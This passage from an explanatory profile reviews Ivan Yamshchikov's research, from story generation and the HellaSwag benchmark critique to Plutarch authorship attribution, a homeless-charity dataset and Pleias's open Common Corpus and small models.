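Yamshchikov and Tikhonov's boldest claim was that this weakness was qualitative and that more data and computing power could not fix it. Only two months later, *The Next Chapter* (2023) reported that GPT-3, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, clearly outperformed earlier story generators. However, GPT-3 sometimes copied long stretches of its prompt, and for one set of prompts it never wrote more than 150 words. The result is therefore evidence against the claim for short stories, but it leaves open whether the claim holds for the longer texts they mainly had in mind.

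Their complaint about evaluation has held up better. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a paper on training small models to tell stories, still says that a good story is hard to define and that existing measures match human judgement poorly. It accepts that models now write fluent, grammatical stories, but adds that they often lose track of facts within the story and struggle with structure. The studies it cites for these weaknesses date from 2019 to 2023, so the criticism may not apply to the newest models.

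In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found components in three models whose activity rises and falls with how story-like a text is. When the team switched off selected sets of these components, the models became worse at predicting text, especially story-like text, and their own writing became less story-like. The models had evidently learned something about narrative from ordinary training, without an agreed definition of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that how this relates to theories of narrative is still an open question.

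### A common-sense test without the questions

In Würzburg, Yamshchikov returned to the problem of faulty measures. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) examines HellaSwag, a benchmark that thousands of people had used to choose models. Yamshchikov is the last of the paper's four authors and listed both CAIRO and Pleias as his affiliations.

*HellaSwag* (2019) introduced the benchmark with the example of a woman who chases a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. Anyone who knows dogs can guess that she will get it wet and it will run away again. A model has to pick the right ending from four. That ending comes from an existing text, either a video description or a WikiHow article, and an early GPT model wrote the other three. The benchmark kept wrong endings that a language model rated as plausible but people found absurd. People got about 95 per cent right, while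 the best models of the time stayed below 50 per cent.

Chizhov and colleagues first had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 questions in the public set. It flagged faulty grammar in almost 40 per cent of the question texts. It rated another ending as good as the official answer in 21 per cent of the questions and found no plausible ending in 4 per cent. These rates are estimates because they rest on one model's ratings.

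The main experiment avoids that weakness. The team removed the question and gave ten models little more than the four endings. In most runs, a model's choice was the ending with the highest average log-probability per token, which is in effect negative cross-entropy. On average, 68 per cent of the choices were the same with and without the question. Replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" dummy text had a similar effect. All ten models beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and all ten answered the same 18 per cent of the questions correctly without seeing them.

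Models that had memorised the benchmark in training could also answer without the question. The team doubts that this is the main explanation, because the models often repeated their wrong choices too. The wording and length of the endings also provide clues. Machine-written endings are often clumsy, and a small Llama model got 72 per cent right when the correct ending was the longest and 59 per cent when a wrong one was.

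Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag does not accurately measure common sense and that nobody should use it in its current state. Their figures suggest a slightly milder verdict, because the question did help the larger Qwen model, which was right 84 per cent of the time with it and about 62 per cent without it. A HellaSwag score combines an understanding of situations with an ability to spot bad sentences, and it does not show how much each contributes.

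They also released GoldenSwag, a cleaned set of 1,525 questions. Small models did worse than chance on it when tested without the question text, partly because the team had removed every question that at least seven of the same ten models could answer that way. Pleias has a stake in the debate because its own small model was among the weakest of the ten on HellaSwag, but the team published its code, so anyone can repeat the test.

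### Who wrote Plutarch's disputed works?

A program that recognises style can help to identify an author even if it judges rewrites poorly. In *BERT in Plutarch's Shadows*, Yamshchikov, Tikhonov and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to three works that scribes handed down under the name of the Greek writer Plutarch (about 45 to 120 CE). Classicists believe he did not write them, and the team looked for statistical evidence about who did. The works are *De Fluviis*, on rivers, *De Musica*, on music, and *Placita Philosophorum*, a digest of philosophers' opinions and a major source for lost ancient thought. The team included Charlotte Schubert of the University of Leipzig, whose chair of ancient history supplied the texts.

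BERT is a type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The team had 1,244 ancient Greek documents with 14.4 million words, too little text to train a BERT model from scratch, so they further trained a modern Greek one on the ancient texts, after removing all accents and other marks. Then they trained it to assign single sentences to one of 16 prolific authors of the first to third centuries or to a category of "others", with 5,080 training sentences for each.

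On 500 further sentences per category, the model was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a simple classifier based on word counts and 6 per cent for random guessing. Skipping the extra training on ancient texts lowered accuracy by only two points. Sentences from the same work could appear in both the training and test sets, which might have inflated the result. The team therefore ran a stricter test with fewer authors, placing each document entirely in one set or the other. BERT reached 83.8 per cent and word counts 75.8, reducing the lead over word counts from 37 points to eight.

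The model recognised 78 per cent of the genuine Plutarch sentences in the test. In the disputed works it rarely did:

| Work | Sentences | Most frequent attributions |
|---|---|---|
| *De Fluviis* | 310 | Athenaeus 22%, others 21%, Strabo 19% |
| *De Musica* | 285 | Athenaeus 21%, Plutarch 18%, Sextus Empiricus 14% |
| *Placita Philosophorum* | 928 | Others 36%, Claudius Ptolemy 20%, Sextus Empiricus 11% |

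A second classifier, which was 79 per cent accurate, sorted sentences by the author's region. It assigned about half the sentences in *De Fluviis* and *De Musica* to the area around Delphi, where Plutarch worked. It assigned only 15 per cent of the *Placita* to that area and a quarter to Alexandria. Yamshchikov and colleagues propose that the *Placita* came from scientific circles in second-century Alexandria, and that *De Fluviis* and *De Musica* may share an author.

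The evidence against Plutarch is the most convincing result, and it agrees with what classicists already thought. The Alexandrian origin is much less certain. The team noticed that the classifier tends to confuse authors who write about similar subjects, and the *Placita* deals with the cosmos, as Ptolemy did. All three works are also full of quotations and summaries, which make any personal style harder to detect. The team warns that the real author may not be among the candidates. They nevertheless say the results narrow the search to the first three centuries CE, although all 16 named candidates come from that period.

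Better models for ancient Greek soon followed. *Exploring Large Language Models for Classical Philology* (2023) presented models trained on ancient texts and criticised an earlier BERT, also built on modern Greek, for ignoring the ancient accents and marks. Schmidt and Yamshchikov (2024) still describe the Plutarch model's results as comparable to those of models trained from scratch on far more Greek. They used a similar method on late Greek works of rhetoric.

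## Open training data and small models in Würzburg and Paris

Much of Yamshchikov's work since his move to Würzburg concerns data that other people can use. One dataset comes from Nochlezhka, a Russian charity that helps homeless people in St Petersburg, Moscow and other cities. In *Rehabilitating Homeless* (2023), Anna Bykova, Nikolay Filippov and Yamshchikov published nine years of the charity's client records, with the names removed, and tried to predict which clients would reach their goals. Bykova and Filippov worked at LEYA, the laboratory Yamshchikov had founded in St Petersburg. The published version gives his affiliation as CAIRO, but the records end in July 2021, so the project probably began while he still headed LEYA.

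### Which clients leave the street

A client who asks a Nochlezhka social worker for help signs a contract with a specific goal, such as replacing a lost passport or obtaining citizenship. The dataset has 6,349 records of such goals for 2,754 people, 2,239 of them men. The team counted a goal as a success if it was fulfilled and as a failure if it lapsed because the client refused or disappeared. They left out 923 records of goals that were still in progress or had gone unmet for other reasons.

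They trained eight kinds of model on 80 per cent of the records and tested them on the rest, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that were correct, and R is the share of actual cases of that outcome that the model predicted. The score is averaged over successes and failures, and a perfect score is 1. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored highest at 0.85. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.65.

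The 0.85 is probably too high. The team split the records at random, so a client with several goals could appear in both the training and the test data. The most important predictor was a note that the client had missed appointments. Social workers can add such notes while a contract is running, and the team counted a client's disappearance as a failure, so the model may often have detected failures that were already under way.

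The results for individual goals are more useful. Clients who wanted to restore documents tended to succeed, while those trying to recover a home lost to fraud tended to fail. Looking for a job with lodging, such as night guard, was associated with success, but joining a programme meant to prepare clients for work was associated with failure. The team suggested that Nochlezhka find employers who house their staff. They warned the social workers that these correlations don't prove causation, and they rejected using the predictions to drop clients who seemed likely to fail.

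Every client had signed a consent form for publication. The team replaced names with numbers, reduced the social workers' notes to tags such as "relatives", and considered the risk of identification low. Some tags are rare, with only two clients tagged for illiteracy and 11 for pregnancy, so someone who already knew one of these clients might find their record.

### The company and the institute

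Pleias works with open data on a far larger scale. Pierre-Carl Langlais, Yamshchikov and Anastasia Stasenko founded it in 2024, according to AI World's *Scaling AI responsibly* (2025). Langlais has a doctorate in information and communication from the Sorbonne and was head of research at the company opsci, according to Mozilla Builders' *Pierre-Carl Langlais*. Stasenko is the chief executive and lectures in data analysis at Sorbonne-Nouvelle University. Yamshchikov is now chief product officer.

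Stasenko's speaker profile for the State of Open Con conference describes Pleias as Franco-German, and its German side is largely in Würzburg. Yamshchikov and Pavel Chizhov, who led the HellaSwag study, both list Pleias and CAIRO as affiliations on the paper about the company's main dataset. *Pleias 1.0* (2025), an account by GENCI, the French agency for scientific supercomputers, includes THWS among the organisations behind the company's first models. The institute's research on language models is hard to separate from the company's.

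Langlais is the first author of three of the four Pleias papers discussed below and the last author of the other. Yamshchikov is the last author of two, the fifth of six authors on another and the third of four on the remaining one.

### Two trillion tokens with a known licence

A pre-training corpus is the large body of text on which a developer trains a language model before any training for particular tasks. Most consist of web pages, many of them under copyright. Developers argue that American fair-use law allows them to train on copyrighted text, but the New York Times, among others, has challenged them in court. Copyright complaints have also forced some collections offline, including Books3, a set of books used to train many models. Researchers can no longer repeat experiments that relied on these collections.

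*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus meant to avoid the problem by being legal for anyone to copy and publish. It holds almost exactly 2 trillion tokens in 517 million documents, all out of copyright or under an open licence.

| Collection | Main contents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Old books, newspapers and magazines | 886 |
| Open Government | Laws, court cases, patents, financial reports | 407 |
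| Open Code | Computer programs | 283 |
| Open Science | Research papers and theses | 281 |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, YouTube transcripts, question-and-answer forums | 73 |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the database Wikidata, written out as text | 68 |

Public domain works make up 57 per cent of the tokens. For old books, the team relied on libraries' guarantees where it could, and otherwise checked the author's dates and the year of the work. It searched the OpenAlex catalogue for research papers and kept only those with one of three permissive licences. Each document has a licence label, so users with stricter requirements can filter the corpus.

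The team left out general web pages because their licences are unreliable. A blog may display a Creative Commons logo that covers only one photograph and not the text. The two million YouTube transcripts have a similar weakness, since uploaders may not have the right to grant the licence they chose.

Old books posed a different problem because text-recognition software makes many mistakes, especially with faded print. To find the worst pages, the team wrote a program that runs a language detector on every stretch of seven words. When the detector can't identify the language of a stretch, the scan is probably bad. On a page from a French newspaper of 1793, the detector failed on 41 per cent of the stretches, although the French National Library estimated that 85 per cent of the document's words were valid.

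A second program, OCRonos, repairs the text, for example by turning "r e dundancy" back into "redundancy". The team built it on Meta's Llama 3 model. OCRonos rarely changes correct words, but it can rewrite badly damaged passages. The corpus then contains a model's reconstruction, which matters more to historians than to most developers.

The team used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, to find personal data such as phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers, and IP and web addresses, and replaced them with realistic invented ones so that models would still learn what such details look like. At first, Presidio caught 55 to 60 per cent of the texts with phone numbers. The team raised this to 85 per cent with its own search patterns.

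Much of the public-domain material is more than 80 years old and contains racist or sexist language that few publishers would print now. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), by Catherine Arnett, Eliot Jones, Yamshchikov and Langlais, introduced Celadon, a filter for such language. It scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of five scales: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence.

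The team used a small sample labelled by people to refine the instructions for a Llama model, which then labelled about 2 million passages. They trained Celadon on 600,000 of these. Langlais and colleagues report that it performs about as well as the Llama model and takes five minutes to label 100,000 passages, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama. That speed makes it practical to filter a corpus of this size. But because Celadon was trained on Llama's labels, it will also have picked up Llama's mistakes about what counts as toxic, for example in a novel from 1850.

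### Whether the models keep up

To test the corpus, the team trained two models on it, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the smaller one on about 1 trillion tokens. They trained the larger one on the whole corpus once and then on a filtered half of it three times, for a total of roughly 5 trillion tokens. The team concluded that both models performed comparably to others of their size.

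They used three multilingual benchmarks. MultiBLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. In XStoryCloze, the model chooses between two endings to a short story, and in XCOPA, between two possible causes or effects of an event. Random guessing scores 50 per cent on all three.

| Model | Grammar | Story endings, 13 languages | Story endings, English | Cause and effect |
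|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.2B | 79.7% | 52.6% | 61.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 79.9% | 59.4% | 69.8% | 59.3% |
| XGLM 1.7B | 71.0% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 57.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 69.9% | 51.7% | 70.4% | 51.8% |

The claim is true only for grammar, where the Pleias model is level with Gemma and well ahead of the other two. Its training on old books shows in its scores of 92.5 per cent in Latin, against 73.0 for Gemma, and 88.7 in ancient Greek, against 75.8.

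On story endings, it trails Gemma in all 13 languages and XGLM in every one but Galician. It comes last of the four models in English and does slightly worse than guessing in Arabic, Burmese and Chinese. Langlais and colleagues write that their models consistently beat OLMo. This is true of the averages, but OLMo, trained mainly on English, leads by almost nine points in that language. The 350-million-parameter model shows the same pattern, with the best grammar score in its group and the lowest averages on the other two tests, but two of the three models it is compared with are larger. Yamshchikov's doubts about benchmarks may extend to these tests, but a flawed test would not obviously favour Gemma over Pleias.

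The amount of training data could explain part of the gap. According to the paper, developers trained recent model families on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and even Qwen 3 0.6B, with half as many parameters as the larger Pleias model, had 36 trillion. These totals don't establish how much data each model in the table was trained on, so the comparison can't separate the effect of open data from the effect of less data. The kind of text may matter too, since patents and nineteenth-century newspapers seem poorly suited to teaching a model how everyday stories end.

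Common Corpus has been more successful when combined with other training data. According to GENCI, developers had used all or part of it to train at least seven European models by September 2025, including Apertus and Salamandra. The team says the corpus alone is big enough only for small models. It adds new material to other collections, since fewer than 2 per cent of the pages from the leading websites in FineWeb, a popular web corpus, overlap with it.

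### Small models that quote their sources

Pleias released its first models, with up to 3 billion parameters, in December 2024, as Willison reported in *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data* (2024). Small models run on cheap computers, but they store fewer facts than large ones and are more likely to generate false ones. Pleias addressed this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches documents relevant to a question and the model uses them to generate an answer, ideally with citations.

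In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained two of the existing models for this job. Open collections contain few examples of someone answering a question from ten documents with exact quotations, so the team used synthetic data, which is training text written by models rather than people.

The team built each example backwards, starting with a passage from Common Corpus and having a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B write a question that the passage could answer. A keyword search added other passages on the same subject. Gemma 3 27B, a larger model, wrote the first 4,000 sets of reasoning and answers, with quotations. After removing invented quotations and other faults, the team trained the 12B model on this set and had it write answers for all 3.1 million questions.

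The team made some examples deliberately difficult. The passage a question was based on usually came first in the search results, so they shuffled the order in half the cases to stop the models from relying on the first source. In 5 per cent they swapped in an unrelated question, to which the correct response is that the sources don't contain the answer. In another 10 per cent the question or some of the sources were in a different language.

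The results were much better than on story endings. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, the Pleias-RAG models matched rivals with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their scores barely fell when the questions were in French, German, Italian or Spanish, while the other models' scores fell by 10 to 35 per cent. The smallest Pleias model at least partly solved 407 of 864 questions that both Qwen 7B and Llama 8B got wrong.

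These scores measure whether the final answer is right, but not whether the quotations support it, even though supporting quotations are the models' main selling point. The judge was Gemma 3 12B, a version of which had also written the training answers, so it may favour answers in a familiar style. Langlais and colleagues also describe a persistent fault. When they asked a model who chess champion Magnus Carlsen's wife was and gave it sources that never mention her, it described his life instead of replying that it couldn't answer.

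The models' small size is still useful because legal assistants built on them run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. These assistants are for people who work with victims of sexual violence in Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

### Baguettotron, trained only on synthetic text

In November 2025 Pleias trained a model, Baguettotron, entirely on synthetic text. According to its online description, the model has 321 million parameters and 80 layers, the successive stages through which a network passes its input. That is unusually deep for such a small model, and the name refers to this long, thin shape. Pleias trained it on 200 billion tokens from SYNTH, a dataset that starts from 50,000 important Wikipedia articles and adds exercises in arithmetic, editing, creative writing and cooking.

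Pleias trained Baguettotron on a fifth as much text as its earlier 350-million-parameter model. On tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and answering from sources, Baguettotron still came close to a Qwen model almost twice its size and clearly beat a Gemma model of similar size. A small amount of synthetic text may be enough because it can spell out the steps of an argument that a Wikipedia article leaves implicit. Pleias also found that scores on the knowledge test began to rise early in training, so it could try deeper designs and see them improve.

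*Baguettotron*, an assessment by the European Open Source AI Index, which has Dutch public funding, confirms that anyone can download both the model of that name and its training data. The licence is a standard open-source one, and the data has detailed documentation. However, the index's reviewers found no training code, no hyperparameters (the settings that control training) and no scientific paper, only a blog post. Outsiders can therefore inspect the training data and train their own model on it, but they can't repeat Pleias's training run exactly.

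### Distress on the Paris metro

Pleias has since applied the method for a customer, the Paris transport operator RATP. *Model in Distress* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 600 million parameters that identifies passengers in distress from their social media posts. Yamshchikov is one of the paper's six authors. Passengers count as in distress if they report an assault or someone fainting in a packed carriage, but not if they complain sarcastically about a late train.

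Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from Google, annotated a small set of tweets, and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B used the annotations to write 1.7 million new tweets. This saved the team the cost of labelling by hand and kept real passengers' messages out of the large training set.

For the test, 407 people who use the network judged 2,000 real tweets, with nine to eleven people judging each one. The model agreed with their verdict in 77 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on whether it reasoned in French or English. This is close to the 80.5 per cent agreement among the judges, and the model did as well as or better than much larger commercial models. Because distress is rare, the team used three language models to select tweets for the test. RATP will see a far lower share of genuine cases in its daily traffic, so the accuracy figure is a poor guide to how many false alarms its staff will have to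 check.

### Whether this is still open data

Pleias could say that its first models had learned from text that anyone may read and republish. It cannot say quite the same of its later models, because they used text generated by other models. Gemma generated the questions, reasoning and answers for Pleias-RAG. In its description of Baguettotron, Pleias mentions fine-tuned models for SYNTH but does not name them.

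Langlais and colleagues chose Gemma 3 because Google allows developers to train other models on its output, and they drew the source passages only from open text. This is a good answer to whether Pleias may legally publish and use the data, but it does not show where the knowledge came from. Google has not opened Gemma's training data to inspection, and anything Gemma learned from copyrighted books or websites can pass into the text it writes. Customers can read every example that Pleias-RAG learned from but cannot trace each one to a human source, so the RAG paper's statement that the models rely exclusively on Common Corpus is too strong.

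The Paris model departs further from the original principle because Gemini is completely closed. This may matter little to RATP, which wanted a model that runs on its own infrastructure and protects passengers' privacy. For a publisher who objects to AI companies using its books without permission, the problem remains with the model that generated the synthetic data.

Pleias's business has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 its home page advertised a "data layer" for other companies' AI and listed three products. Synth generates specialised training data on a customer's own computers. Stratum turns a company's scattered documents into a structured collection that AI agents can search, and screens out personal details. Pleias offers Common Corpus as a source of rights-cleared text for models and search systems. The company also builds models to order, and RATP already uses the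 Paris model, under the name Sillon. Since Common Corpus is free to download, Pleias presumably earns its money from preparing data and adapting models for customers.
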